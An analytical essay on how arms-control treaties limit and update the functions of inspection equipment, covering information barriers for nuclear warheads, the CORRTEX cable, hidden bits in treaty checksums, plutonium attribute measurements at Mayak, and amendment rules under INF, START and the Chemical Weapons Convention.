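The 2010 list requires that the inspected party be able to verify at the point of entry, usually an airport, that the equipment suppresses unrelated information. Without this check, a government would have to rely on someone else's description of the software when letting a very capable instrument into a chemical plant.

The OPCW list gives the inspected party things to check, although it does not prescribe a test. The software and hardware must be in a form that is easy to compare with a verified original. One dedicated processor controls the instrument and another collects the data. The list forbids hidden data storage, and the computer that analyses the results has a detachable hard disk. The Secretariat must also approve each program written for a particular kind of inspection.

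Under the list, each state should have access to every item well before an inspection team lands, so that it can learn how the item works. A state that does not get this access may refuse the item. At the airport, the state may also exclude equipment that does not match its approved description.

An obvious test would be to inject a mixture of a relevant chemical and an ordinary solvent, and confirm that only the relevant chemical shows up. This would show that the equipment suppressed that solvent during the test, but it would not reveal a hidden switch of the kind Tolk warned about. Comparing the software with the original would detect an altered program but not a flaw in the original, and the inspected party would have to trust the comparison tool.

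The arrangement also depends on who holds the instrument. The Secretariat both approves the software and sends the inspectors who use it, which would be a poor safeguard in a treaty between two rivals. But the Secretariat serves all the member states and has less use for a company's secrets than a competing government would. That may be why states are willing to rely on software to suppress data here.

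### From a warhead to a light

Governments are much more cautious about nuclear warheads. Detailed measurements of a warhead's radiation can reveal the materials inside and some of their arrangement. A weapons laboratory would not be satisfied with keeping such measurements on a disk in joint custody, because it would want the inspectors never to see the data.

An information barrier suppresses what an instrument measures as strictly as engineers can manage. *Use of Information Barriers to Protect Classified Information* (MacArthur, Johnson and colleagues, 1998) describes one for checking surplus weapons material. For example, the parties might agree that an object passes if it contains more than a certain mass of plutonium. A detector picks up the object's radiation, a processor turns the signals into data, and an analyser estimates the mass and compares it with the threshold. Only the result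 of that comparison crosses to the unclassified side, where it could switch on a green or red light.

Information can leave the equipment by paths other than the simple, planned one. A computer's power use varies with what it is calculating, so the designers filter the power supply. The equipment also gives off faint radio signals, so they add shielding. Technicians need access for repairs, which is another possible path. Even an error message is a problem, because a control signal sent into the secret side creates a connection that might also carry information out. MacArthur and colleagues treat every crossing into or out of the secret side as a potential vulnerability and suggest several layers of protection, so that no single failure exposes the data.

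A barrier's effectiveness also depends on what people carry into the room. If an inspector brings a separate radiation detector, even to check the main one, that detector measures the warhead without a barrier. MacArthur and colleagues extend the warning to the film badges that record a person's radiation dose, which are ordinary safety equipment but have an excess function near a warhead.

A yes-or-no answer creates its own disputes. According to MacArthur and colleagues, the inspected party mainly wants to avoid the rejection of a genuine item and the inspecting party the acceptance of a fake, and the two must agree on one set of acceptable error rates. If the red light comes on for a genuine warhead, the parties can't settle the matter by looking at the data together, so they need a way to find and fix faults that keeps the data secret.

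### The requirements of 1999

American laboratories tried to standardise these designs at a workshop in Albuquerque in February 1999. The workshop's report, which Fuller (2012) published as *The Functional Requirements and Design Basis for Information Barriers*, covers the requirements for a barrier and the main design elements that should meet them. The working group's present and former chairs summarised the two top-level requirements in *Information barriers* (2001): the host must be sure that its classified information stays protected, and the inspecting party must be confident that the system takes measurements, processes them and presents its conclusion accurately and reproducibly.

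*Information barriers* gives the US position that, unless the parties have agreed to share warhead design information, protecting it is "paramount" and takes priority over the inspecting party's need for confidence. In practice, if a shielded box keeps the data safer but makes the electronics harder to inspect, the shielding is kept. In a reciprocal treaty, this meant the United States would be less certain about Russian warheads.

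Later that year, *Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration Attribute Measurement System with Information Barrier* (Whiteson and MacArthur, 1999) set out requirements for a demonstration system. It defined a "functional requirement" as something the system has to do, as distinct from a recommended way of doing it. This gives engineers freedom, but it also lets in excess functions. For example, a handful of logic gates or a laptop can meet a requirement to compare a number with a threshold, but the laptop can also do many other things.

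For this reason the designers also wanted simplicity. MacArthur and colleagues had asked for as few custom software modules as possible, each small and simple. They wanted each module's specification to state its assumptions and every party to review the source code. They also suggested that logging in might require two people, one from the host and one from the inspecting party, and that the software should keep as little data as possible between inspections.

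Their software list still included an operating system and a compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions. Both are usually far larger than the custom modules. Reviewing every line of a small threshold program would not help much if the operating system could store a copy of the spectrum.

### More equipment to trust

An information barrier is meant to settle doubts about a detector, but it also adds hardware and software that both parties may doubt. Brotz, Polack and colleagues (2023) make this objection in *Development of a General, Modular, Reprogrammable Information Barrier for Arms Control Applications*. They say barriers help with the host's certification but make authentication harder, because all but the simplest measurements need a complex processor.

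Inspectors would understandably be uneasy, because when a genuine warhead is in front of the detector, they can't tell a working system from one that always shows a green light. They can test the system beforehand with unclassified objects that should pass or fail, but once it has measured something secret, they may lose access to its most important parts.

Some designers have responded by building equipment that does less. *Building a dedicated information barrier system for warhead and sensitive item verification* (Zuhoski and colleagues, Brookhaven National Laboratory, 1999) describes CIVET, a system built only for this task that had checked warheads and their components in American government exercises. *Information Protection & Information Barriers*, a reading list from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, includes a 2009 system with "Minimum Functionality" in its name. Kütt and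 Glaser's 6502 prototype and the analog neutron-beam design take the same approach.

With single-purpose devices, the parties may need a new device for each new measurement, and they would have to repeat all the checks each time. If a treaty requires several kinds of measurement, examining all the simple devices could take longer than examining one complicated device.

Brotz and colleagues propose the opposite, a single barrier for many measurements. They build it around a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose circuits the user can rearrange by loading a configuration file. They argue such a chip carries fewer unneeded functions than a microprocessor. The parties could use the same hardware with different sensors and reuse parts of the programming, so they would not need new certification and authentication procedures for every system.

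A year later, Brotz, Polack and colleagues (2024) divided the work between the parties in *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware*. The host supplies the hardware that handles the secret data, and the inspecting party supplies the firmware. Each party also brings its own unit to receive the non-secret result. The host can be fairly sure that hardware it built contains no foreign transmitter, and the inspectors know what calculation they programmed it to perform.

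This division is clever, but it leaves each party with a risk. The host's hardware might not run the inspectors' program faithfully, and the program could be written to hide part of the secret in its result. The host can read the program before running it, and a one-bit result can reveal very little. Brotz and colleagues present the scheme as a design concept, and it would need hostile testing before either government relied on it.

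The reprogrammable barrier also makes it harder to keep a function list short. A party that wants another measurement only has to propose a new file, whereas with a dedicated device it would have to propose, build and examine another machine. Certifying the hardware once saves a lot of work, but it does not establish that each later program is harmless. The parties would have to treat every program as a new item on the list. Otherwise, part of the work saved would be checks they still needed to do.

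Physicists at Princeton and elsewhere have tried to avoid needing the barrier by keeping the secret out of the measurement. NTI's list includes several of their papers on this "zero-knowledge" verification. In one version, the host secretly loads each detector with a starting count before the inspection. If a genuine warhead should add 300 counts at one position and 700 at another, the starting counts are 700 and 300, and both detectors finish at 1,000. A fake would produce uneven totals. Because the equal totals from a genuine warhead reveal nothing about its shape, no software has to suppress that information. Inspectors still need to be sure that the host loaded the detectors honestly, so they can choose at random which set to use on a trusted reference warhead and which on the item being tested.

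### A cable beside a nuclear explosion

A barrier works best when the parties can test it repeatedly and the object being measured stays still, and a nuclear test meets neither condition. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1974), usually called the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited underground tests above 150 kilotons. They observed it without ratifying it while they argued about verification. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) recounts how they renegotiated the verification arrangements between 1982 and 1990, and how the treaty entered into force with a long new protocol in December 1990.

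States can estimate the yield of an underground explosion from seismic waves recorded far away. The Reagan administration preferred a hydrodynamic method, which measures the shock wave in the rock near the explosion. According to *Monitoring yields of underground nuclear tests using hydrodynamic methods*, the shock wave's initial speed increases with yield, but the method is more intrusive than seismic ones.

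The American version, CORRTEX, used an electrical cable in a separate hole. *Test ban compliance*, an article in *Science*, puts this hole roughly 50 feet (15 metres) from the one holding the bomb. As the shock wave advanced, it crushed and short-circuited the cable. A suitcase-sized unit on the surface tracked how quickly the cable got shorter, which gave the speed of the shock and so an estimate of the yield.

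That puts a foreign cable very close to a nuclear weapon when it explodes. Any electrical cable can act as an antenna, and the weapon's electromagnetic pulse could carry information about its design. An escort could not stop an excess measurement halfway through, and nobody could repeat the test if the equipment had recorded too much.

The protocol limits the equipment partly by defining what it measures. It defines the inspecting party's "sensing elements and cables" as those that directly measure the position of the shock front over time, and the definition includes no general right to study the explosion. Transducers, a separate item, can record other properties of the shock wave, such as the stress in the rock and the speed of its particles. The protocol allows them only for explosions with a planned yield above 50 kilotons and a layout that differs from the standard ones it describes.

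The list therefore includes the extra function, but only for certain cases. In a standard layout, the shock should spread predictably, so measuring its position is enough. An unusual layout could distort the shock, which is presumably why the inspectors get more instruments. The inspected party can usually avoid these instruments by choosing a standard layout. For unusual tests above 50 kilotons, the inspecting party can also require a reference test, measure its yield directly, and compare that yield with its seismic estimates of both explosions.

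The 50-kiloton threshold applies to the planned yield, which the inspected party declares. A government could keep the cables away by declaring 49 kilotons, but to break the treaty it would then have to set off an explosion three times that size, which foreign seismographs would have a good chance of detecting. For the first five years, the protocol also provides that if one state conducts fewer than two tests with planned yields above 50 kilotons in a year, the other may use the hydrodynamic method on two of the first state's largest tests.

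This kind of limit requires less of the electronics than an information barrier does, because the parties decide in advance which instruments go into the ground. But engineers still have to check the equipment against the definition, so that the testing state knows a cable installed to measure position sends back nothing else.

### Hidden bits in a necessary checksum

Inspectors or escorts could stand near all the equipment described so far, at least until the countdown. In the 1970s, American planners considered monitoring missile silos with sealed, unattended devices that would respond to Soviet queries. ScienceBlogs (2018) recounts this from a 1996 chapter by Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at Sandia National Laboratories.

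In that account, the United States would move 100 missiles among 1,000 silos, along with dummy loads, so that the Soviets would not know which silos to attack. The Soviets still had to be able to count the missiles. A sealed unit in each silo would sense whether a missile was there and report "missile" or "no missile". The Soviets would query all 1,000 units and expect no more than 100 positive answers.

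The Soviets also had to know that the Americans had not altered the answers, so each unit would contain a Soviet-built cryptographic module that attached a checksum to the answer. The Americans could read the answer, but the checksum would look to them like random digits. Simmons realised that the module's designers could hide a message in those digits.

Suppose, in a made-up example, that the checksum is 20 bits long, which gives about a million possible values, and that only one is valid for each answer. A forger then has a one-in-a-million chance of guessing it. But the Soviets could secretly program the system to accept 1,024 different values for the same answer, and have the module choose one. The choice would convey ten hidden bits, enough to give each of the 1,000 silos its own label. The forger's chances would improve to one in 1,024, but the visible answer would not change, and the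 Americans could not detect the scheme without the Soviet key. If the Soviets could match the labels to the silos, they would know where the missiles were.

The historical details are uncertain. The ScienceBlogs author could not work out exactly how Simmons's method worked, and reports that Simmons illustrated the chapter with old notes he no longer understood. A reader of the blog also doubted Simmons's claim that the plan involved Minuteman missiles. The National Security Agency, which had helped develop the system, reportedly accepted that the attack worked in theory but thought it would be easy to prevent. The United States never used the system, which Simmons attributed to its cost.

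The underlying problem is real, and it also affects modern digital signatures. In the Digital Signature Algorithm, a widely used standard, the signing device normally picks a random number for each signature. As a reader explained in a comment on the ScienceBlogs post, a device can use a hidden message instead of that number.

Without the checksum, the Soviets would have had no reason to believe the answers, so the parties could not have solved this by removing it from the function list. They could have agreed on a method that allowed exactly one checksum for each answer, but the Americans would still have needed to confirm that the module followed it. The Soviets could have handed over each key after it expired so that the Americans could recompute the old checksums, but any hidden bits would already have reached Moscow by then.

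## How function lists grow

A treaty's function list can change without requirement creep. A *replacement* swaps a worn-out part for a new one that does the same job. A *correction* repairs a listed function, such as a test, that turned out not to work. An *adaptation* responds to a change in the activity under inspection, such as a factory making a different product. *Creep* is a fourth kind of change, in which the list grows without anyone reconsidering it as a whole. The parties can also deliberately write a longer list, which is none of these four.

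American and Russian efforts in the 1990s to check plutonium from dismantled weapons illustrate all of these. The United States was helping fund a storage facility at Mayak, a Russian nuclear complex, and wanted to measure what went into it. A separate project, the Trilateral Initiative of 1996, was meant to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verify surplus weapons material in both countries.

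Both projects relied on *attributes*, which are properties that the equipment behind its information barrier reports only as present or absent, such as containing more than 500 grams of plutonium. Johnson (2000), in *Attributes and Thresholds in Measurements for Transparency Initiatives*, sums up the approach with the saying that if something looks, walks and quacks like a duck, we'll call it a duck.

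### Four kinds of change in one programme

Whiteson and MacArthur expected nuclear verification to continue for many years, so they wanted essential parts to remain available. Replacing a failed detector with another of the same model leaves the function list unchanged. They also wanted the system to be easy to upgrade as new techniques appeared, but an upgrade is harder to classify. A new computer might do the old one's calculation and also have a hard drive, which the Trilateral specification ruled out, so replacing the part would also add a capability.

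*Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) describes two American prototypes with an open mode, in which inspectors can see all the data from unclassified samples, and a secure mode, which gives only yes-or-no answers. Both had intermittent faults that appeared only in secure mode, when nobody could see what had gone wrong. Langner and colleagues suggest a private display of error codes for the host, behind a one-way barrier so that inspectors know the host is not using it to tamper. The display would measure nothing new, but it would be an extra output for the parties to agree on and check.

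American officials wanted to measure the shape of the plutonium pieces bound for Mayak as evidence that they came from weapons. According to *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1999), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, Russian officials said they would reshape every piece before shipping it. *A Dictionary for Transparency* (Kouzes, 2001) describes a plan to store about 4 kilograms of plutonium in each container, as two balls. A test for the shape of a weapon part is of little use on a pair of balls, so the sensible way to adapt to Russia's plans was to drop the test.

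The clearest requirement creep at Mayak was in the building, and it came from the inspected party. In 1998 the US Defense Department refused to pay about $76 million for items that included a garage, a car wash, a bus station and an oversized heating plant. Russian officials returned to the request that November, arguing that they needed several of these items to get the store certified for operation. The Americans rejected almost everything, but agreed to fund a fire station and reconsider the heating, because both were part of running the store safely. Since they were being asked to pay, the Americans had a reason to compare each request with the purpose of the project. A new function for a measuring device may cost so little that nobody makes that comparison.

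GAO's figures also show why a rising budget is a poor measure of creep. The estimated American cost of the store went from $275 million to $413 million while its planned size halved. New infrastructure accounted for $36 million of the $138 million increase. GAO blames the rise mainly on Russia's failure to pay its share.

### Three attributes, six and four

The Trilateral experts, who had worked together since December 1997, agreed on three attributes. The object had to contain plutonium, the plutonium had to be weapons-grade, and its mass had to exceed a threshold, which they had not yet set in 2001. Weapons-grade plutonium contains little of the isotope plutonium-240, so they tested for a ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 below 0.1. Johnson gives a ratio of about 0.25 for reactor-grade plutonium.

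On 16 August 2000, American scientists at Los Alamos showed a Russian delegation a system that measured six attributes. The object measured was the plutonium core, or pit, of a nuclear weapon, according to *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration (FMTTD)*. The next summer, MacArthur, Fillmore and colleagues (2001), in *Technical Statement of Work for the Attribute Measurement System with Information Barrier*, specified a system for Mayak to measure four attributes. The table shows the thresholds and detectors of the 2000 demonstration, taken from Bukharin's *Russian and US technology development in support of nuclear warhead and material*.

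| Attribute | Test in 2000 | Detector | Trilateral list | Mayak list, 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium present | Gamma-ray peaks at three energies | Germanium | Yes | Yes |
| Weapons-grade | Isotope ratio below 0.1 | Germanium | Yes | Yes |
| Mass | Over 500 grams | Neutron counter and germanium | Yes | Yes |
| Metal, not oxide | Less than 10% oxide | Neutron counter and germanium | No | Yes |
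| Age | Separated before 1 January 1997 | Germanium | No | No |
| Symmetry | Eight groups of tubes within 15% of their average | Neutron counter | No | No |

The germanium detector measures the energies of gamma rays, which differ from isotope to isotope. The neutron counter detects neutrons that arrive almost together, as they do when an atom splits.

Johnson explains why the list was longer. The demonstration was supposed to show that a piece of plutonium had once been an intact weapon component. Such a component should be a fairly large amount of weapons-grade metal in a definite shape. It should also be old, because an agreement on Russian and American reactors had kept plutonium made since the start of 1997 out of weapons. No radiation measurement could directly prove that a piece of unknown shape was metal, so the scientists tested for the absence of oxide instead.

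They also considered a test for gallium, which weapon makers add to plutonium metal to stabilise it. Trials on unclassified pieces that contained gallium found no clear sign of it, and the scientists dropped the idea.

Johnson gives a reason for each attribute but does not say which agency asked for it. GAO reports that the Defense Department wanted to confirm that the plutonium at Mayak came from dismantled weapons, and that American officials had drawn up several criteria for this. By early 1999 Russian negotiators had accepted measurements to show that the material was weapons-grade, but not the shape measurement or the other criteria. Bukharin adds that the Defense and Energy departments set up a joint committee that year to direct the American technology work.

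Going from three attributes to six was therefore a deliberately wider test rather than creep. Whiteson and MacArthur listed all six together in October 1999, ten months before the demonstration. Langner and colleagues say the demonstration took place outside the Trilateral Initiative, although many of the same experts worked on both. The Trilateral list did not grow afterwards either. A Russian weapons laboratory in Sarov later built a system for it, which Livke, Hauck and colleagues describe as reporting three attributes: plutonium present, a mass above 2 kilograms and an isotope ratio below 0.1.

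The Mayak specification dropped age and symmetry. Russia's reshaping plan would explain the omission of symmetry, but reshaping alone would not prevent measurements of age. Perhaps the Americans saw less value in measuring age once they could no longer hope to identify intact components, or perhaps Russia objected.

The six-attribute machine could still have led to requirement creep. Bukharin thought its attributes might be applicable to the Trilateral Initiative, and a negotiator could have pointed to the working prototype and proposed them one at a time. *Third Generation Attribute Measurement System*, by Archer, describes a later American project that extended the measurements from plutonium to highly enriched uranium and high explosives. The project was meant to check the dismantlement of whole weapons, so the longer list again came with a bigger task.

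### Why the next function looks cheap

One more function can seem to add few parts even when the whole list needs many. In a simple model, each function f needs a set of parts, T(f), and the trusted base of a list L, written U(L), is the union of these sets for every function on L. U(L) includes each part once, however many functions use it, so adding f enlarges the trusted base only by the parts in T(f) that are not already in U(L).

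This cost can only fall or stay the same as the list grows. If list M includes everything on list L, then U(M) includes everything in U(L), so any part that f would add to U(M) would also be new to U(L).

Bukharin describes the detectors and programs in enough detail to try this on plutonium. In the table below, the information barrier counts as one part, although it contains many. The programs named Pu-300, Pu-600 and Pu-900 analyse gamma rays in narrow bands near 300, 600 and 900 kiloelectronvolts.

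| Function, in order of addition | New parts | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium present | Barrier, germanium detector, Pu-300, Pu-600 | 4 |
| Weapons-grade | None | 4 |
| Mass | Neutron counter, mass program | 6 |
| Metal, not oxide | Pu-900, neutron test for oxide | 8 |
| Age | None | 8 |
| Symmetry | Symmetry program | 9 |

The first three functions need six parts and the next three add only three more, all of them software, so doubling the number of functions increases the number of parts by half. The demonstration used a second germanium detector for the oxide test, so counting physical boxes would add one more.

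The order in which the parties add functions affects which one seems to require the most parts. If they had started with mass, it would have required five parts, and the weapons-grade test would still have added none. For the same reason, removing a function may eliminate very few parts. Dropping age and symmetry reduces the count only from nine to eight, because other functions need everything except the symmetry program. A party that wants a shorter list therefore has trouble showing that it would reduce the number of parts.

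Some additions are expensive. Adding uranium to the list would probably have required new equipment. Uranium-235 emits only weak gamma rays, and according to Bukharin, nobody had found a usable attribute for highly enriched uranium that a passive detector could measure directly.

A general-purpose processor makes the effect much stronger. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the processor and its operating system take 100 days to examine and each function that runs on it takes one more, while a separate circuit for each function would take 10 days. Each time someone proposes another function, the processor looks better because it adds one day instead of ten. But the processor requires more examination in total until the list reaches 12 functions, when it takes 112 days and the circuits take 120. If the parties count only hardware, later functions on the processor appear to add nothing to the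 total.

The American team demonstrated the first Trilateral prototype in June 1999. Langner and colleagues say that part of it was standard IAEA software on a desktop computer, and part was a custom microcomputer that ran minimal software. The specification that followed removed unnecessary functions from the software and put the programs in memory that nobody could rewrite. Adding a function would then require at least a new memory chip, which the other party could notice and refuse.

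### Costs outside the parts count

Estimating the plutonium's age adds no parts in the model, but it adds code. To confirm that plutonium is present, the Pu-300 program only has to find a peak near 345 kiloelectronvolts. To estimate age, it must measure peaks from americium-241 and two plutonium isotopes, then work out how long the americium has been building up. Someone has to check the extra code for the hidden switches that Tolk warned about. The contractor for Mayak would have had to deliver commented source code, instructions for rebuilding the program, production lot numbers for the components, and X-rays of the hardware.

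Functions can also interfere with one another. A list of n functions has n(n−1)/2 pairs that might interact, so three functions have 3 pairs, four have 6 and six have 15. Each addition creates more new pairs than the last because the new function might interact with every function already on the list. The sixth plutonium attribute adds one part and five pairs. Cutting the list from six to four removes only one of the nine parts but nine of the 15 pairs.

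Some of these interactions are real. The neutron counter mainly detects plutonium-240, so the mass calculation needs the isotope ratio to estimate the plutonium-239. If the counter indicates 60 grams of plutonium-240, a ratio of 0.06 gives a total of 1,060 grams. Johnson accepts that the measured ratio could be wrong by perhaps 10 per cent. At 0.066, the total is only 969 grams, so an error that hardly affects the weapons-grade test could cause an object near the mass threshold to fail. Combining the two measurements also affects secrecy, because the computer has to store some classified data briefly.

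The oxide test may also be unreliable for an object that fails the weapons-grade test. One part of it uses a neutron measurement that is always above 0.5 for plutonium oxide, but Bukharin states this only for plutonium with an isotope ratio below 0.1.

The pair count is a crude measure because many pairs never interact and some faults involve three functions at once. It is the number of combinations engineers have to consider, which may be far more than the number of faults they find. Whiteson and MacArthur similarly warned that secure hardware elements could still leak secrets through their interaction.

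A longer list also produces more false alarms if an object has to pass every test. Suppose each test wrongly rejects a genuine item one time in a hundred, independently of the others. Three tests would reject about 3 per cent of genuine items, and six would reject nearly 6 per cent. The draft Mayak agreement would have let American monitors scan up to 120 containers a year. At that limit, they could expect three or four false alarms a year with three tests and about seven with six. Bukharin notes that anomalies are hard, perhaps impossible, to resolve with attributes, and each false alarm could become a diplomatic dispute.

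Equipment with fewer functions can require the parties to store more secret information. Until 1999 the favoured method for checking warheads was the *template*, which compares an object's radiation with a stored record from a reference object. A template has one function, to show whether the two match, but the parties have to keep a detailed secret measurement between inspections. They don't need to store such a measurement if the equipment checks a list of six attributes instead.

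### Where the pressure comes from

The union model predicts that function lists grow because equipment has spare capability. Once a germanium detector is in the room, an official who wants to know the plutonium's age can ask for a new calculation instead of a new machine. Langner and colleagues wrote that the six-attribute prototype demonstrated the "versatility" of the information barrier. An inspected party could reasonably worry about that versatility.

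New suspicions also lead to requests. When the Russians said they would reshape the plutonium before it reached Mayak, the Americans had doubts about the material and asked for access to a second site, the reshaping plant, to measure it there first. Russian negotiators refused because the United States was not funding any work at that plant and because the measurements might reveal secrets.

Legislatures can ask for more monitoring before they ratify a treaty or pay for a project. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty gained its long protocol in the 16 years before it entered into force. The US Congress barred the Defense Department from committing its 1998 funds for Mayak until the US and Russian governments had an agreement that included "the principle of transparency". Such a demand gives negotiators leverage but leaves open how many functions would satisfy it.

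Agencies on both the inspecting and the inspected side add their own requirements. Langner and colleagues describe *signal splitters*, devices that would let the plant's owner use the same expensive detectors for its own accounting of nuclear material. This could save money, but both parties would have to examine another component and another path for secret data. Kouzes lists at least seven Russian bodies with some role in certifying the Mayak equipment, and any of them might have wanted changes.

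A function list can grow without any formal addition if its entries are open-ended. The Trilateral specification permitted a way to archive the yes-or-no results but left the details for later, so the archive could be a paper printout or a computer disk. Later requirements can also remove a risky function. In *Information Barrier Functional Requirements*, MacArthur and Whiteson (1998) allowed the equipment to archive some classified data, provided that the inspecting party could not read it and the inspected party could not alter it. By October 1999, their requirements for the six-attribute demonstration prohibited any archive of classified data.

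### When the short list was wrong

An inspecting party can reply that the short list was never enough to answer the question. Johnson considers plutonium from a planned American plant for taking weapon pits apart. It would be old, weapons-grade and present in large amounts, and it might be metal. Of the properties on the list, only its shape would distinguish it from an intact weapon component, so measuring the three Trilateral attributes would not tell the two apart.

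That was presumably acceptable for a project meant to put surplus plutonium under inspection, whatever its form. It was a more serious problem at Mayak, where one American objective was to store only material from dismantled weapons. Russia could have filled the building with other weapons-grade plutonium without dismantling any warheads. Russian negotiators offered written pledges that the material came from weapons, but the Americans wanted the measurements so they would not have to rely on pledges.

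The original agreement did not make clear whether it covered the extra tests. In January 1996 the Russian minister for atomic energy had accepted measures that would let the United States confirm how Russia used the store. An American could read that as including where the plutonium came from, while a Russian could read it as covering only what happened to the plutonium after it arrived. Each side could therefore believe that the other was changing the terms.

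The inspecting party can also openly offer something in return for a better list. The United States was buying low-enriched uranium that Russia made by diluting uranium from weapons. According to another GAO report, Russian officials agreed in October 1996 to stronger monitoring in exchange for a $100 million advance on future deliveries. The Americans gained the right to check for weapons-grade uranium with portable equipment and to install instruments that continuously monitored the dilution. Similarly, the Defense Department planned to make weapons-origin measurements at Mayak a condition of any help with preparing and packing the plutonium.

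But an inspecting party can also argue repeatedly that a list is too short. Bukharin reports a belief that every intact pit should have all six properties, but an object with all six is not necessarily a pit. A state with old weapons-grade metal in stock could presumably cast a symmetrical piece that passes all six tests. An inspecting party could cite that possibility to demand a seventh test, then find a way to cheat the seventh and demand an eighth. Its case is stronger when it can name a likely object that the current list would wrongly accept, as Johnson did with the plutonium from the disassembly plant.

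## Rules for changing an agreed list, and what slow rules cost

An equipment list starts to go out of date as soon as the parties sign it, so they need rules for changing it. Requiring everyone's consent for every change makes it hard to add new functions, but also hard to add spare parts.

The table compares the rules in four agreements. Earlier sections introduced three of them. The fourth is the 1992 Treaty on Open Skies, whose members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory.

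| Agreement and type of change | Who proposes | Who decides | Consent needed | What holds meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF: similar replacement | Inspecting party | The two parties, at the time of the swap | Both | The listed item |
| INF: new procedure with the same result | Either party | The two parties, then their joint commission | Both | The old procedure, or the new one after provisional agreement |
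| INF: amendment to the memorandum | Either party | The two governments | Both | The old text |
| START: technical change to an annex | Any party | Joint commission | All parties | The old text |
| Chemical Weapons Convention: new entry | Technical Secretariat | Conference of all member states | Consensus if possible, otherwise two-thirds of those voting | The old list |
| Chemical Weapons Convention: new model under an existing entry | Technical Secretariat | Nobody votes | None, but states get about a month's notice | The older model |
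| Open Skies: new or better type of sensor | Any member | Joint commission | No member objects | The existing sensors |
| Open Skies: a particular aircraft and its sensors | The aircraft's owner | The states that examine it | All of them | The aircraft stays out of use |

In nearly every row, the old list stays in force while the parties disagree. This usually favours the inspected party, because inspectors who want a new tool, or a substitute for a broken one, have to wait.

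### Changes that did not count as amendments

A formal amendment to the INF Treaty would have needed ratification, which in the United States meant another Senate vote. The negotiators avoided this for technical matters by letting amendments to the memorandum hosted by FAS take effect on the day the two governments signed them. The memorandum also allowed some changes that did not count as amendments.

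Under the substitution clause for the monitoring posts at Votkinsk and Magna, the inspecting party could swap a listed item for maintenance, repair or replacement if the new item had a similar purpose and similar characteristics. Both parties had to agree at the time of the swap that the items were similar, so the inspected party could still veto it.

The treaty allowed portal monitoring for 13 years, so the clause had to work for a long time. Anyone replacing the Votkinsk post's IBM computer a few years later would have had trouble finding another hard disk as small as 20 megabytes. A much larger disk has the same purpose but can hold many more X-ray images. The clause gave no figure for how different a "similar" item could be, so the people at the site had to decide.

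The parties could provisionally agree to use a different procedure, provided it achieved the same result, until their joint body, the Special Verification Commission, reached a final agreement. This let the people at the gate fix a clumsy routine without waiting for the commission in Geneva. However, the clause set no deadline for the commission, so an interim procedure could in principle have lasted as long as the monitoring.

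The treaty also let the commission agree on measures to improve its "viability and effectiveness". That phrase could cover almost anything, since nearly every new sensor makes verification more effective. In the memorandum, the parties used this power to make four practical changes to the inspection protocol, none of which gave a device a new function. They allowed larger cargo aircraft to deliver equipment, raised the number of deputy team leaders at a monitoring post from one to four, and made the inspected party pay for local transport and the direct telephone lines to the inspectors' embassy.

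The memorandum added flashlights and magnetic compasses to the inspectors' portable equipment, under a phrase in the protocol that allowed "other equipment, as agreed by the Parties". The addition came 18 months after the treaty entered into force and was useful almost at once. Flashlights had been on the list for eleven weeks when American inspectors counted the stages of the disputed missile at Votkinsk in March 1990.

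### START's open entries

START let its Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission change the inspection protocol and its annexes without a treaty amendment, provided the change did not affect the parties' substantive rights or obligations. All the parties had to agree, and there were five after the Soviet Union broke up.

The commission used this power often. The US State Department's *Equipment for Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*, START's Annex 8 as revised in 2002, has footnotes at 13 places that credit the wording to four numbered commission agreements. Nine of the 13 cite Agreement No. 40, which covered both sides' radiation detectors, among other things.

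Most of these changes look like corrections or clarifications. Agreement No. 19, for instance, introduced the long airport test for satellite positioning receivers. The test added pages to the annex but no function to the receiver, so counting pages would exaggerate how much the function list grew.

Agreement No. 25 revised the heading of a section on heavy bomber displays so that it also covers displays of long-range non-nuclear cruise missiles. Inspectors could therefore use the listed measuring and radiation equipment at these displays too, although each device did the same job as before. An inspected party that watches only for new devices could miss this kind of expansion.

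The negotiators also left some entries in the annexes open. Annex 8 lists weighing devices "as agreed by the Parties" in the commission, to confirm the launch weight of a new type of missile. The parties can choose the scales later, but can use them only for that purpose. With an open entry like this, an inspected party still has a fairly clear idea of what it has accepted.

Annex 9, on permanent monitoring posts, is looser. In the US State Department's *Characteristics and Methods of Use of Equipment*, each of the eight equipment lists ends with "other equipment", subject to the parties' agreement. That entry is one of only two on the Soviet list for watching a factory's perimeter. The inspected party could refuse any particular item, but the parties could add items without reopening the annex, and the entry doesn't limit what those items could do.

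START had much quicker rules for changing inspectors. The United States and Soviet Union's *Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities* let each side revise its list of inspectors once every 21 days, by up to 30 names at a time. The other side could object to an inspector only because of a criminal indictment or conviction, or an earlier expulsion, but it could reject for any reason the monitors who lived at a factory gate.

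This rule limits how quickly the list can change and which reasons for a veto are allowed. It probably suited lists of inspectors better than lists of equipment, because a new inspector has roughly the same capabilities as the last one, while a new computer may have different ones.

### Twelve years for a sun hat

The Conference of the States Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention, where every member state has a seat, approved the first list of inspection equipment in May 1997. The Secretariat's inspectors soon found gaps. In the OPCW's *List of New Inspection Equipment and Revised Specifications for Approved Inspection Equipment* (1998), the Director-General asked the Conference to approve 19 new items and ten revisions to existing ones.

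Some requests concerned basic safety. Inspectors wanted duct tape to seal the gap between their gloves and protective suits, where a chemical agent could get in, and a miner's lamp to keep both hands free in the dark. They also had no approved clothing for rain or strong sun, so the Director-General asked for waterproofs and a wide-brimmed sun hat in mildew-resistant fabric.

The same document asked for four kinds of monitoring equipment, mainly to save money at plants that destroyed chemical weapons:

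- closed-circuit cameras that could pan, tilt, zoom and turn through 360 degrees, with at least a month of recordings
- trackers that could report an item's position to within 25 metres, carry sensors for movement or door openings, and send encrypted data to headquarters by satellite
- monitors that detected whether liquid was flowing in a pipe
- a photographic system that built a three-dimensional model of a plant and automatically flagged changes between visits.

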